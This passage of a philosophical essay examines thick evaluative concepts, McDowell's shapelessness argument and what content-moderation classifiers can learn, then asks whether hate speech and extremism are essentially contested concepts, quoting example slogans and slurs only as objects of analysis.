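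People can also set the evaluation aside. They might say that, whether or not Isolde is chaste, her sexual restraint is nothing to admire. In an example from the philosopher Matti Eklund, a visitor enjoys a carnival but complains that it wasn't lewd and hopes it will be next year. The visitor seems to use "lewd" to describe the usual sort of display without condemning it.

Other examples favour the view that evaluation is part of the meaning. It sounds contradictory to say that mocking an insecure person for fun is cruel but not bad in any way. Brent Kyle argues in *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?* that many thick concepts entail an evaluation. He also offers an explanation for the reluctance to use "chaste". "Isolde isn't chaste" suggests that she is unchaste, much as "He isn't happy" suggests that he is unhappy. Asking whether she is chaste implies that somebody could be, which a person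 who rejects the ideal may not accept.

An experiment described in The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* did not fully support either side. The researchers asked how contradictory it sounded to use a thick term and then cancel its evaluation. It sounded more contradictory than cancelling a mere suggestion, such as that someone who answers an invitation with "I have to work" will not come, but less contradictory than cancelling something a sentence strictly entails. The ratings also depended strongly on whether the evaluation was positive or negative.

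The dispute affects how to describe annotators' work. Suppose a platform bans lewd images and employs a moderator who sees nothing wrong with them. She can learn what her employer calls lewd and label the images accordingly. If Väyrynen is right, her labels are literally true, though they may suggest disapproval she doesn't feel. If Kyle is right, she is using the word as if in quotation marks. She may produce the same labels either way, provided she understands what others object to.

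### The outsider

McDowell's best-known argument, from a 1981 paper, is about an imagined outsider to a fairly close-knit moral community who lacks even that understanding. Applied to the word "lewd", the argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. If an evaluation-free description fitted exactly the things that the community calls lewd, the outsider could learn to apply "lewd" to new cases without grasping what the community has against them.
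2. The outsider could not learn to do this.
3. Therefore, no such description exists.

Philosophers call the broader thesis behind this argument "shapelessness". It holds that the things a thick concept covers have nothing in common that anyone could describe without evaluating them. This is stronger than the claim that the dictionary contains no such description, because it implies that even a complete scientific study of lewd acts would not produce one.

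The first premise is open to doubt. People used the word "water" competently long before anyone knew that water was H2O. Similarly, some unknown description might fit lewd acts exactly, but it would not help the outsider until somebody found it. A defender of the argument could answer that the outsider might find it in principle, given unlimited time and memory. But then the second premise has to mean that the outsider would fail even under those conditions, and an ordinary visitor's difficulties are weak evidence for that. It is hard to find a sense of "could" that makes both premises clearly true.

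The second premise is plausible for ordinary visitors. A visitor who thought "lewd" meant "sexually explicit" would misapply it to an anatomy lecture, and might not recognize a joke as lewd if it contained no explicit word. But Williams allowed that an anthropologist could learn such a word if she could "grasp imaginatively" its evaluative point, without sharing it. The premise therefore applies only to someone who lacks this imaginative grasp. It is also unclear what such a person may know. "These people would be embarrassed if their children saw this" is a plain fact about the community, and an outsider who collected enough such facts might predict its use of "lewd" quite well. One could say either that she had grasped the evaluative point or that she had predicted the word's use without grasping it.

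Even if both premises are true, the lack of a description that people could find and use does not establish shapelessness. Väyrynen notes in *Shapelessness in Context* that a pattern too complex for language or thought would still be a pattern. He found no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature, and McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice against it. Väyrynen also doubts that shapelessness is special to values. Different creatures in pain may have nothing in common that anyone could state without psychological terms, and if "pain" is shapeless in this way, the reason has nothing to do with evaluation.

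### Must a learnable word follow a pattern?

A more direct objection starts from the fact that people learn these words. A child hears "cruel" applied to a limited number of acts and then applies it to new ones, mostly as other people do. If the first acts had nothing in common, she would have no basis for applying the word to others. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) therefore argued in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* that the descriptive facts must contain some pattern that moral words follow.

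They also pointed out that moral judgements closely track descriptive information. For example, someone learns that a friend broke a promise and judges the act wrong. She then learns that breaking it saved a life and judges it right. When she later learns that many more people died as a result, she returns to her first view. The underlying principle is that words apply to things because of what those things are like. Tsu's *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) examines this principle.

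A defender of shapelessness can accept that principle. It implies that two acts cannot differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some other way, but not that all cruel acts resemble one another in a way that people could describe without evaluation. The child may be picking up an evaluative resemblance, which she notices because she already minds when others suffer. Children may learn "funny" in a similar way. A pun and a man falling into a pond have little in common, but both make the child laugh, which helps her apply the word to the next joke.

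Jackson, Pettit and Smith could reply that laughter has causes, so some pattern in the jokes and in human psychology must explain it. That seems right, but the pattern might be extremely complicated, and much of it might concern the people laughing. Tsu concludes that their argument gives no compelling reason to reject shapelessness. Their argument does show that people who learn a word must be responding to something, but not that a learner with different responses, or none, would find the same thing.

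### What a classifier can learn by imitation

A classifier learns from labelled examples, so nobody needs to state the pattern for it. Shapelessness would not prevent this. For any finite collection of posts, some evaluation-free rule will sort them correctly, even if the rule is only a list of the posts and their correct labels. The shapelessness thesis is about every case to which a word could apply, including cases nobody has met yet.

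A classifier can therefore score well on familiar material even if the concept is shapeless. Hakimi and colleagues, for example, drew their test and training comments from the same source. Success on such a test shows that past labelling is regular enough to predict labels for similar comments, which McDowell had no reason to deny.

It is less clear whether a classifier is an outsider in McDowell's sense. A program that only counts words comes close. A large language model, however, was trained on a lot of text in which people condemn, excuse and mock one another and explain why. Whether or not this amounts to grasping an evaluative point, the model did not learn only from descriptions free of evaluation, so its successes don't refute the second premise.

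Trained classifiers could still give us reason to doubt that thick concepts are shapeless, meaning that the cases they apply to share nothing that can be stated without evaluative words. A trained network is a very long calculation, and an engineer could write out every step without using an evaluative word. If a network applied "cruel" as competent speakers would in every possible case, there would be an evaluation-free rule for cruelty, although it would be too long for anyone to read. A defender of shapelessness might reply that such a rule does not identify a real similarity between cruel acts. That reply is consistent, but it would make shapelessness a claim about which rules people find intelligible, and engineers could largely ignore it.

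Imitation also has limits that do not depend on shapelessness. To master a word, in McDowell's sense, a person must be able to recognise mistakes in her own use of it. A classifier can help to find a label that differs from those on similar examples, but training it to match labels does not enable it to detect that most of them were wrong. If annotators spent years marking a form of abuse as acceptable because nobody took it seriously, a classifier trained on their labels will mark it as acceptable too.

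McDowell's community also agreed on how to apply its words. If A and B both label the training posts, the classifier has no single practice to imitate. Its output for "Send them all back" may depend on which of them labeled more of the similar comments.

### New slurs, irony and reclaimed words

If thick concepts are shapeless, a classifier that has learned only non-evaluative features of past posts should do worst where those features no longer correlate with what people object to.

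Suppose users of a forum begin to call a minority "lamps". The old labels don't connect lamps with contempt, but a person who understands contempt will probably recognise the new slur after reading a few posts. A classifier might also catch it if the surrounding words resemble older abuse, so a slur in unfamiliar surroundings is a harder test. Irony creates the opposite problem, as in "Yes, a family of five with a pushchair, clearly an invasion", which uses the vocabulary of anti-immigrant posts to ridicule them. With reclaimed words, the hostile and friendly texts may be identical, since members of a group sometimes greet one another with a word that outsiders use to insult them.

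Failures in these cases would not establish shapelessness, because they have simpler explanations. A reclaimed word is hard to classify partly because the text often does not show who wrote it. A new slur is hard because the training data contain no examples. A program that identifies mushrooms from photographs will also fail on a species it has never seen, but this does not show that mushrooms have nothing in common. The errors that Tonneau and colleagues found, where classifiers confused profane tweets with hateful ones, are also weak evidence, because whether a tweet attacks a protected group is largely a descriptive question, and the classifiers were getting it wrong.

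Errors would be better evidence for shapelessness if they remained after engineers had given the classifier the speaker's identity, the rest of the conversation and many examples. They would also have to be more common than errors for an equally complex category that isn't evaluative, such as painful conditions. Otherwise they might reflect complexity alone, as Väyrynen's argument suggests. They should also become rarer when the classifier learns from people's explanations of what they find hateful.

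A system could be restricted to evaluation-free facts about each post, such as who wrote it, to whom, about which group and with what result. If it matched competent speakers' judgments through several years of new slurs and changing jokes, without any new labels, the shapelessness thesis would be much harder to believe. A short evaluation-free definition that did as well would be even stronger evidence against the thesis, since people could read it and see what the posts had in common.

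## Is hate speech an essentially contested concept?

Countries have punished, or tried to punish, very different things as hate speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* reproduces a list of examples by the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh, including racist chants at football matches, a call to burn down a mosque, denial of the Holocaust, the slogan "Arabs out of France", and leaflets in which a political party promised to remove "undesired aliens" from the Netherlands. Most readers will see why these belong together, but it is hard to say what they share. The chants insult people to their faces, Holocaust denial is a false claim about history, and the leaflets contain a policy promise.

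### Four ways to define it

The legal scholar Robert Post identified four bases for defining hate speech: the harm it causes, the ideas it conveys, the kinds of words it contains, and its connection to human dignity.

Definitions based on harm concern what happens to the targets. The philosopher Susan Brison defines hate speech as speech that vilifies people because of a characteristic such as race, sex or religion, and that also abuses someone face to face, creates a hostile or intimidating environment, or amounts to a libel on the group.

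Content-based definitions identify hate speech by its message. Parekh defines it as speech that expresses or stirs up hatred against a group identified by a feature such as race or religion. This definition requires an account of what it means to express hatred. A message might count because the speaker feels hatred or because it is likely to arouse hatred in an audience, and either can happen without the other. Post also wanted to separate outrageous speech from speech that is contentious but observes the usual decencies of argument. He relied on a society's own norms to make this distinction, which is a problem for minorities with little influence over those norms.

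Definitions based on types of words cover slurs and other expressions that most people in a society recognise as derogatory. A program could apply such a definition with little more than a list of those expressions.

Waldron defended a definition of hate speech based on dignity. He thought hate speech undermines people's "basic social standing", meaning their recognition as social equals and as bearers of rights. He compared it to a slow-acting poison, because one flyer may do little but many gradually take away a minority's assurance that the people around them accept them as equals. German law similarly prohibits attacks on human dignity that insult, maliciously malign or defame part of the population.

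Many definitions combine these bases. The United Nations convention against racial discrimination, for example, refers to both the content of speech and its harmful consequences. Post wanted lawmakers to stipulate whichever definition achieves their aims with acceptable drawbacks. He did not think any definition captures the essence of hate speech.

### Four cases

The slogan "Arabs out of France" contains no slur, so a definition based on types of words does not cover it, but a definition based on content does if a demand to expel an ethnic group expresses hatred of that group. The slogan also fits Waldron's account, since one of his examples is a flyer that reads "Muslims Out!" Whether it meets Brison's definition depends on the circumstances. It could make a neighbourhood intimidating if it covered the walls, but a single sticker on a motorway bridge might not.

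The Stanford entry compares this slogan with a milder sentence, "Only French nationals should occupy France", and supposes that the two have roughly the same content. A content definition should then treat them alike, which some people will see as an advantage, because a speaker could not escape the label by being polite. Taken literally, though, the two differ, because the milder sentence would exclude Belgians but let the many Arabs who are French nationals stay. It may be a coded version of the slogan or an extreme opinion about immigration, depending on what the speaker and the audience understand by it. The verdict on dignity is therefore uncertain too, since the sentence denies Arab citizens equal standing only if it implies that they are not really French. Its politeness also makes intimidation less likely.

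In the third case, a member of a group greets a friend from the same group with a reclaimed slur. A definition based on types of words counts the greeting as hate speech, which seems wrong. The other definitions normally exclude it, because the speaker vilifies nobody, expresses no hatred and does not lower anyone's standing.

Finally, suppose a stranger shouts "white devil" at a white passer-by in a country where white people are the dominant group. Brison's definition covers this insult because it is face-to-face abuse based on race. Parekh's also covers it, since his definition does not require the target to be a minority. Under a definition based on wording, the phrase counts as hate speech if enough people recognise it as a slur. But Waldron was concerned with the assurance of equal standing owed to members of non-dominant groups, and the insult is unlikely to make the passer-by doubt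 that society regards him as an equal.

| | Harm | Content | Type of words | Dignity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Arabs out of France" | If it intimidates | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Only French nationals should occupy France" | If it intimidates, which is less likely | If it is code for the slogan | No | If it is code for the slogan |
| Reclaimed slur between friends | No | No | Yes | No |
| "White devil", shouted at a stranger | Yes | Yes | If people recognise it as a slur | Probably not |

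No two columns match, and the verdicts based on words are almost the reverse of those based on dignity. The conditional entries show that people who agree on a basis can still disagree about a case.

In this scheme, annotator A's concern with equal standing belongs to a dignity definition, while annotator B's test is closer to a content definition with Post's allowance for contentious opinions.

### Gallie's conditions

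Hate speech meets Gallie's first condition, that the concept be evaluative. The chapter *Conceptual Frontiers in the Understanding of Hate Speech* calls the ordinary concept of hate speech a thick one, and adds that it implies a reason for condemning the speech, such as contempt for a racial group. Gallie's own examples, however, are terms of praise, like the title of champions that every team in his imaginary sport wants, whereas nobody wants to be called a hate speaker.

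People compete to apply the term "hate speech" to others and to keep it away from themselves. Some would rather abandon the term, much as people who see nothing admirable in sexual restraint avoid the word "chaste". According to the chapter, the alt-right and civil libertarians often use the phrase near words like "censorship" and "political correctness", and they disapprove of the people who apply it to others.

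This difference matters less if the condemnation depends on something people value. Van der Burg allowed that a contestable concept may refer to an ideal indirectly. Hate speech plausibly does, because people condemn it for violating an ideal of equal standing or mutual respect. People who disagree about what the ideal requires will also disagree about what violates it.

The concept is clearly complex. *Conceptual Frontiers in the Understanding of Hate Speech* lists five respects in which examples of hate speech resemble one another (target, style, message, act and effect) but finds no feature common to all the examples. People can also rank the concept's elements in different ways. They reasonably disagree about whether hate speech is wrong because of the speaker's intentions, the psychological damage, the injury to dignity, the subordination of a group or the danger to public order. Two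 people who accept all of these reasons can still disagree about which matters most, and will then judge the four cases differently.

Openness is equally easy to establish. Mari Matsuda and other American legal scholars introduced the phrase "hate speech" in the late 1980s, in response to racist speech that they thought the law handled badly. They could not have foreseen everything it would be applied to. In 2022 the Canadian MP Ya'ara Saks told parliament that "honk honk", a catchphrase of the Freedom Convoy protests, was neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler". A critic replied on social media that "I'm not voting Liberal" would be next. Speakers will keep inventing codes, and other people will have to decide whether each new one is similar enough to earlier cases to count as hate speech.

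It is less clear that the parties recognise one another's criteria. Some religious speakers accused of spreading hateful stereotypes have accused their critics of stereotyping them. They reject the charge but evidently understand the criterion behind it, since they use it themselves. Other people see the accusation only as a way to silence them, with no criterion behind it. Gallie's condition therefore holds for some disputants but not others. Van der Burg's weaker condition, that people appeal to the concept in debate, plainly holds.

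The exemplar is the most difficult of Gallie's conditions for hate speech to meet. *Conceptual Frontiers in the Understanding of Hate Speech* names exemplars, including racial slurs against Black people, comparisons of Jews to rats, and denial of the Holocaust, and says that the phrase ordinarily means "something like" these. But these are typical examples rather than the admired model that Gallie had in mind, and the people who argue about hate speech do not claim to be carrying on their tradition. The long effort to protect minorities from such speech is not a shared model either, because opponents of hate speech laws tend to appeal to the tradition of free speech instead.

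The last condition is that competition improves what people compete over. For hate speech, what might improve is the public's understanding of why such speech is wrong. The chapter gives a fairly hopeful account of this, arguing that a loose, shared phrase lets opponents air their grievances without violence and may lead to compromise. It also describes spirals in which each side answers alleged hate speech with more of its own. Both surely happen, so it is at best uncertain whether hate speech meets this condition.

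Hate speech can still be an essentially contested concept even though it fails the last two conditions, because Gallie did not use them to define the term. But without an exemplar, something else has to explain how the rivals can be disputing the same concept. On Evnine's stricter account, which requires an exemplar, neither hate speech nor freedom is an essentially contested concept.

Typical examples can supply part of what is missing. If two people agree that monkey noises aimed at a Black footballer are hate speech, they have enough in common to argue about whether "Arabs out of France" is similar in the ways that matter. Both are also trying to say what is wrong with attacking people for belonging to a group, and Waldron suggested that the parties to such disputes often share a problem in this way.

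### Brown's diagnosis

A simpler explanation is that people mean different things by "hate speech". Brown (2017), in *What is Hate Speech?*, distinguishes legal concepts of hate speech from an ordinary one. Some legal scholars define hate speech according to a particular body of law, such as the incitement laws of England and Wales. Others describe a class of similar laws, and others a wide range, from group libel to rules on media stereotyping. These scholars often contradict one another partly because they are describing different things.

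People apply the phrase "hate speech" to events that no court is likely to consider. In a 2005 episode of *South Park*, for instance, a boy gives a school presentation claiming that red-haired children have no souls, and a classmate calls it hate speech. Liberal progressives have used the phrase most, but Brown notes that some political and religious conservatives now use it for attacks on their own beliefs. By complaining about "so-called hate speech", even people who dislike the phrase acknowledge that it has an ordinary meaning.

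Brown argues that the ordinary concept of hate speech has no definition. He calls it a "family resemblances" concept, an idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who used games as his example. Chess resembles football in having a winner, and football resembles a child's game of catch in using a ball, but there may be no feature that all games share. Similarly, a racial slur may resemble a threat in its effect on the victim, and a threat may resemble a pamphlet in its message. In the second part of his article, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Brown concludes that "hate speech" is an equivocal term with a family of meanings.

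He also rejects what he calls the myth of hate, the assumption that hate speech must involve feelings or attitudes of hatred. *Conceptual Frontiers in the Understanding of Hate Speech*, which develops the same analysis, gives the example of someone who says that all Jews are moneylenders. People may properly call this hate speech without supposing that the speaker feels hatred, since the speaker may believe a false stereotype learned in childhood. The term "hate speech" is misleading in the same way as "microaggression", which people apply to many remarks that are not aggressive.

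Some theorists have tried to keep hatred in the definition by analysing it as a combination of other states. The psychologist Robert Sternberg, for example, combined anger, contempt and disgust. This doesn't help with speakers who feel none of these, such as those who mock a minority for amusement. A theorist could add ridicule, and then something else for each new counterexample, but "hatred" would then mean only whatever accompanies hate speech. If hatred is not essential to hate speech, it is a mistake to reject hate speech laws on the ground that they punish an emotion.

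### From ambiguity to contestedness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Brown's view that "hate speech" is systematically ambiguous. It adds that people typically call the term essentially contested, and that the search for a universal definition is therefore futile.

The ambiguity of a word does not show that the concept is contested. "Bank" has no single definition because it can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, but nobody contests the concept of a bank. A search for one definition would fail for both ambiguous and contested words, which may be why ambiguity and contestedness are easy to confuse.

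Family resemblance does not show that a concept is essentially contested. Games may have no feature in common, but people seldom argue about whether chess is a game. For a dispute to last, people also need reasons to give some resemblances more weight than others.

Hate speech meets that requirement, as one attempt to refine Brown's analysis illustrates. *Conceptual Frontiers in the Understanding of Hate Speech* proposes that a remark is hate speech if, in at least four of the five respects, it resembles the exemplars about as closely as they resemble one another. Applying this test involves judging which similarities matter. The chapter argues that abuse of white people can meet the test, because it resembles the exemplars in target, style and other respects. Someone who thinks the main wrong of hate speech is the subordination of disadvantaged groups will find the resemblance superficial.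 The Stanford entry's conclusion may therefore be right, even though ambiguity is the wrong reason for it.

### What separate terms can cure

Giving each meaning its own term should end a dispute that comes from ambiguity, but not one that arises because the concept is contested.

Some disputes over what counts as hate speech seem resolvable with clearer terms. Researchers have found that journalists describe remarks in their local communities as "not hate speech, but…", partly because they know the remarks are lawful and partly because they still find them objectionable. A reader who insists that such a remark is hate speech may agree with the journalist on both points. *Conceptual Frontiers in the Understanding of Hate Speech* distinguishes "ordinary hate speech" from "unlawful hate speech", and using those terms would resolve such a dispute.

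A post can be ambiguous too. Facebook removed a post containing a Burmese word that can refer either to China or to the Chinese people. The Oversight Board concluded from the context that the user meant the Chinese state. Facebook and the Board disagreed about what the user had said, and could have done so even if they agreed on what hate speech is.

Other disputes are harder to resolve. Some Muslim states hold that defamation of religion is unlawful hate speech and other states deny it, although both sides mean the legal concept. We also cannot treat the phrase as having a separate meaning on each platform. If "hate speech" simply meant whatever Facebook prohibits, the sensible complaint "Facebook allows this speech even though it is hate speech" would be a contradiction.

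Proposals to replace the phrase "hate speech" have a similar problem. The philosopher Dirk Kindermann has argued for "discriminatory speech". The chapter argues that this term would leave out abuse of dominant groups, such as "white devil", and that people should be able to condemn such abuse as hate speech without making it illegal. A person who objects to hate speech because it keeps disadvantaged groups down might well see the omission as an improvement. The two sides would then have to repeat their argument about hate speech to choose a replacement.

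One could reply that new terms would at least reduce the argument to a question of policy. Suppose A and B agree to call speech "exclusionary" if it denies a group equal standing and "contemptuous" if it expresses contempt. They could then agree that "Send them all back" is exclusionary but not contemptuous. On this view, they would only have to settle which kind of speech a platform should remove, and they could do that without using the phrase "hate speech".

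This is partly right, and a platform could write both categories into its rules. But A and B may disagree about more than removal. Many people who oppose hate speech laws think that "Arabs out of France" is hateful but should still be legal. A and B could both want the platform to leave the comment up, yet disagree about whether it deserves the condemnation that "hate speech" expresses. Expressing that condemnation is one of the main purposes of the ordinary phrase, so they would still disagree about when to apply it.

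"Hate speech" therefore seems to be both ambiguous and contested. Separate terms can distinguish its legal senses from its ordinary one, but the ordinary concept remains contested if rivals need to share only typical examples and a common problem to be disagreeing about the same concept.

### How people use the phrase

Brown relied largely on his own sense of which uses of the phrase are acceptable. In *What is Hate Speech?*, Lepoutre, Vilar-Lluch and colleagues (2023) studied a corpus of 255 reports about hate speech, totalling about 164,000 words, from British national and local newspapers published between 1990 and 2021. They identified words that were unusually frequent in the reports and words that often appeared near "hate speech", and read excerpts to see how writers used these words. They then checked the results against a collection of 38 billion words from English-language websites.

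The phrase "hate speech" is strongly negative. Writers describe people as "spewing" it, a verb they otherwise use with words such as "venom", "lava" and "bile". They also write about combating or battling hate speech, and compare its spread to wildfire. This is good evidence that the ordinary concept is evaluative, as Gallie's account requires.

The researchers also found that the phrase "hate speech" was closely associated with the law. In the newspapers it typically appeared in articles about banning, criminalising or prosecuting hate speech, and on the websites it often occurred near "prosecute", "convict" and "arrest". The ordinary concept may include the idea of legal regulation, or people may switch between an ordinary concept and a legal one, as Brown's analysis suggests. Lepoutre and colleagues accept that these explanations are extremely difficult to separate, but they cite experiments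 in which people tended to give legal terms their ordinary meaning when these appeared in a newspaper. Those results make constant switching less likely but do not exclude it.

*Understanding and appraising 'hate speech'* (Vilar-Lluch, 2023), a companion paper by one of the team, seems at first to contradict Brown on hatred. It uses the same newspaper reports and web collection, so its results are not independent of the team's. Vilar-Lluch counted phrases in which "hate" modifies another noun. In the web collection, "hate crime" appeared 67,459 times, "hate speech" 39,422 times and "hate group" 14,228 times. She concluded that hate is a core characteristic of hate speech but does not on its own make something hate speech.

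These counts do not refute Brown. Vilar-Lluch leaves open whether "hate" in such phrases means hatred or some milder dislike. Such counts are also better evidence of what is typical of a term than of what it can cover. The legal scholar Kevin Tobia illustrates this with the word "vehicle", which typically means something like a car but can properly be used for a canoe. Similarly, hatred might be typical of hate speech without being essential to it.

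A more basic limit of a corpus is that counting the words around "hate speech" does not show whether two writers who apply the term to different things disagree about one concept or mean different concepts by it. Looking at what happens when someone challenges the label helps to tell these cases apart.

David Boromisza-Habashi did fieldwork on Hungarian public debate, where people dispute the use of *gyűlöletbeszéd*, the word for hate speech. *Conceptual Frontiers in the Understanding of Hate Speech* reports his finding that invoking another meaning of the word had become an "easy out" for speakers publicly accused of hate speech. For example, a politician might calmly propose evicting a minority from a town. If a critic called the proposal hate speech, the politician could answer that hate speech means shouting abuse, and that he never raised his voice.

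Boromisza-Habashi concluded from this that the term's meanings may be too disputed for opponents of racism, who need a word that will persuade an audience that a speaker has broken a norm. His finding fits both diagnoses. If the politician is exploiting an ambiguity, the critic can say which meaning she intends and repeat the charge, but this will not move him if he sincerely believes that a calm proposal cannot be hateful. A politician who changes his definition whenever someone accuses him is not defending a conception of hate speech.

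### Hate and offence

Some of the apparent dispute about hate speech may be about offence. One possible distinction is that culture determines what counts as hate speech, whereas offence varies from reader to reader. If so, two competent annotators from the same culture should agree about which posts are hate speech, even when different posts upset them.

There are good reasons to separate hate speech from offence. A joke about baldness may offend one bald man and amuse another, and neither has made a mistake. But people who call a post hate speech usually expect others to agree, and give reasons that do not depend on their own feelings. Vilar-Lluch concludes that several things distinguish hate speech from offence: threats, denigration because of a protected characteristic, the potential to cause harm, and the intention to stir up hatred. She questions a broad definition from research on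 automatic detection that treats many kinds of insult as hate speech. One of its examples is an abusive message that tells someone to kill himself but does not refer to any group.

It is less plausible that a culture fixes the answer, because its members may not share its supposed norms. *Conceptual Frontiers in the Understanding of Hate Speech* cites a 1987 study that asked 164 American college students for the worst thing a man could call a woman. Men were likely to answer "lesbian", whereas women chose words such as "bitch" or "mean". A rule based on the most widely recognised taboos could therefore reflect the views of whichever group has more influence, as critics of Post's appeal to social norms also feared.

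Even a norm that everyone recognises is open to criticism. Most people treat racial slurs as hate speech but not insults about weight, and a person who is proud of being fat may think this distinction is unjust. He knows what people in his culture count as hate speech and argues that they should also count insults about weight. His complaint seems to be an intelligible attempt to change people's minds about what is hateful. If the culture's norms determined what hate speech is, he would instead be misunderstanding the term, like someone who calls a canoe a car.

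Letting the targets decide what counts as hate speech doesn't avoid the dispute. On a strongly subjective definition, hate speech is whatever its targets would call hate speech, which lets them include remarks they merely dislike. A weaker version sets objective criteria, such as a message of racial inferiority, and gives priority to the targets' view of whether a remark meets those criteria. But members of a targeted group may disagree with one another, and some people will object to giving one side's judgement priority.

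The distinction between hate and offence is still useful for labelling. An annotator who says that a post doesn't offend her is reporting her own reaction, and can hardly be wrong about it. If she says that it isn't hate speech, she may have missed a threat or a code word, or relied on a poor reason. Findings about one kind of label may therefore not hold for the other. Sandri and colleagues traced most disagreements to annotators' own beliefs or sensitivities, but they studied judgements of offensiveness, and the proportion could be quite different for hate speech.

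## Is extremism an essentially contested concept?

The word "extremist" has two common readings. On the relative reading, extremists hold views far from the political centre of their society. On the substantive reading, a view is extremist if it has a certain content, such as hostility to an out-group (a group seen as "them" rather than "us"), even if most people hold it.

### Distance or content

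The two readings give different results for the British campaign for women's suffrage. In the 1860s most members of parliament opposed giving women the vote. Women have voted on the same terms as men since 1928, and a politician who wanted to reverse this would now be far from the centre. On the relative reading, the demand for women's votes was once extremist and stopped being so without changing. On the reading that requires hostility to an out-group, it was never extremist. Some militants smashed windows and set fire to buildings, and those methods may have been extreme, but that is a separate question from whether their demand was.

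Martin Luther King accepted the label "extremist" in a 1963 letter from jail in Birmingham, Alabama, replying to white clergymen who had criticised the protests he was leading there. The philosopher Quassim Cassam, in an interview with WhoWhatWhy, recalls King writing that the question was not whether to be extremists but whether to be extremists for injustice or for justice. This fits the relative reading, since King was far from the centre of white opinion in Alabama and thought the centre was wrong. He may also have meant strength of commitment, since the letter calls Jesus an extremist for love, but he can hardly have meant that he was hostile to an out-group.

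Segregation is the reverse case. In *extremism DEFINED*, the extremism researcher J. M. Berger counts the Jim Crow laws, which enforced segregation in the American South, as extremist because they targeted people for their identity. Most white voters in Alabama supported those laws when Martin Luther King Jr. was jailed there. If extremism is measured by distance from the political centre, and white opinion is taken as that centre, King was the extremist and the segregationists were moderates. Under Berger's definition, the segregationists were the extremists and King was not.

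British officials also use the substantive reading, at least sometimes. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Sara Khan, the government's commissioner for countering extremism from 2018 to 2021, said that calls to deport British citizens from ethnic minorities had moved from the fringe of the extreme right into the mainstream, and described this as the mainstreaming of extremist narratives. If extremism were only distance from the centre, the calls would have become less extremist as they gained support, and she would have had less reason for concern.

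The relative reading requires someone to choose whose opinions set the centre and along which line to measure distance from it, even though it looks easier to measure because a survey can show how many people hold a view. Cassam (2020), in *Why extremism is a question of psychology, not politics*, points out that the militant group Isis has no obvious place on the left-right spectrum. It is also unclear why being far from the centre should be a fault. The philosopher David Coady argues that calling people extremists diverts attention from what they believe to how socially acceptable their beliefs are. There is precedent for his worry, since defenders of slavery accused abolitionists such as William Lloyd Garrison of fanaticism (Cassam, 2021).

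Some disputes about extremism would end if people used separate terms for distance from the mainstream and hostility to an out-group. A historian could call the early suffrage campaigners "fringe" but not "hostile to an out-group", and few people would disagree with either description. Much of the remaining dispute is among people who define extremism by its content but disagree about what that content is.

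### Ideas, methods and mindsets

Cassam distinguishes three kinds of extremism. Ideological extremists take certain political ideas to their limits, methods extremists use extreme methods to pursue their aims, and psychological extremists have an extremist mindset. One person can be all three, but a hermit who writes pamphlets in favour of abolishing every government might be only an ideological extremist.

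Cassam describes people with an extremist mindset as preoccupied with purity and with their own victimhood, real or imagined. They see compromise as betrayal, and often hate people on their own side who have "sold out" more than they hate their opponents. They don't care much about the damage their policies cause. They expect a utopia, see conspiracies everywhere, and feel anger, resentment and self-pity. Cassam thinks this mindset explains why people at opposite ends of politics can seem so alike.

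People who accept Cassam's description of the extremist mindset can still disagree about who fits it. Cassam uses it to compare ardent supporters of Brexit and of remaining in the European Union. He concludes that the mindset is detectable on the Leave side, with its talk of an oppressed nation and a "clean" Brexit, but not among Remainers, whom he thinks stubborn at worst. A Leaver could accept every item on his list and reply that self-government was worth the economic damage, which is a value judgement rather than indifference to consequences. The Leaver could add that some Remainers were rather indifferent to the consequences of ignoring a referendum. Cassam considers this last point and says it is not enough to make their mindset extremist. He may be right, but his answer depends on a view about which consequences matter.

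The commentary *Mindsets and narratives* questions whether Cassam's approach is too individualistic, and asks how an extremist's mindset relates to the narratives extremists share. The objection matters for labelling text because a post may repeat a conspiracy story without showing whether its author is resentful, bored or joking.

### Can a definition avoid judging the cause?

The simplest way to keep politics out of the definition is to say that extremists use or support violence. By this test Isis is extremist, but the climate movement Extinction Rebellion is not, although British counterterrorism police had listed it as extremist. The African National Congress is harder to classify. It used violence against apartheid, and Nelson Mandela defended this by arguing that the cause was just and there was no alternative. Cassam concludes that arguments over whether a violent movement is extremist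 are partly about its cause and its alternatives.

Methods could instead be judged extreme by their cruelty, whatever the cause, but Cassam finds two problems with this proposal in *Replies to Elizabeth Frazer and Daniel Gordon*, a response to two commentators on his book about extremism. When Isis locked a captured Jordanian pilot in a cage and burned him alive, the cruelty seems enough to make the method extreme. But cruelty depends partly on context, since people in Tudor England regarded beheading as the humane alternative to worse punishments. Some extreme methods are also not obviously cruel. Bobby Sands, an IRA prisoner, starved himself to death over 66 days to win political status for prisoners, which was extreme in the sense that very few people could do it.

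Cassam therefore defends what he calls contextualism, the view that whether a method makes someone a methods extremist depends on its context, including whether the cause is just. People who use necessary, proportionate and discriminating violence in a just cause need not be extremists. A supporter of the suffragettes could then argue that women without a vote had few other ways to change the law. An opponent could reply that peaceful suffrage societies were already making progress.

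Gordon objects that Cassam's account brings us "back to square one", because we can't identify extreme methods until we have judged the cause. Cassam denies that his account is circular, since he does not define extreme methods as whatever extremists use. He accepts that it is normative, meaning that applying it requires judgements about what is right.

Peels (2022), in *Normativity in analysing extremism and fundamentalism*, raises the practical difficulty that social scientists classifying an organisation would have to decide whether its cause was just and its violence excessive, which seems at odds with scholarly neutrality. Cassam replies that researchers manage to study child abuse, although "harm to a child" is thoroughly normative.

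The comparison helps Cassam only where people broadly agree. Researchers can study broken bones in infants without arguing about what harm is, but those who study smacking have to argue about it. Two political scientists who knew the same facts about South Africa in 1961 could disagree about whether peaceful options remained, and would then classify the ANC differently. A research team can stipulate what counts as disproportionate violence, and its coders may then agree closely. A survey can also measure how many people consider a bombing disproportionate. On Cassam's account, though, the classification depends on whether the bombing was disproportionate, and neither procedure establishes that.

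Cassam calls extremism "irreducibly normative and essentially contested" and regards applying the label as a political act. Cassam (2021) also says that calling someone an extremist both describes and evaluates them, which makes extremism a thick concept.

### Frazer's proposal to debunk the concept

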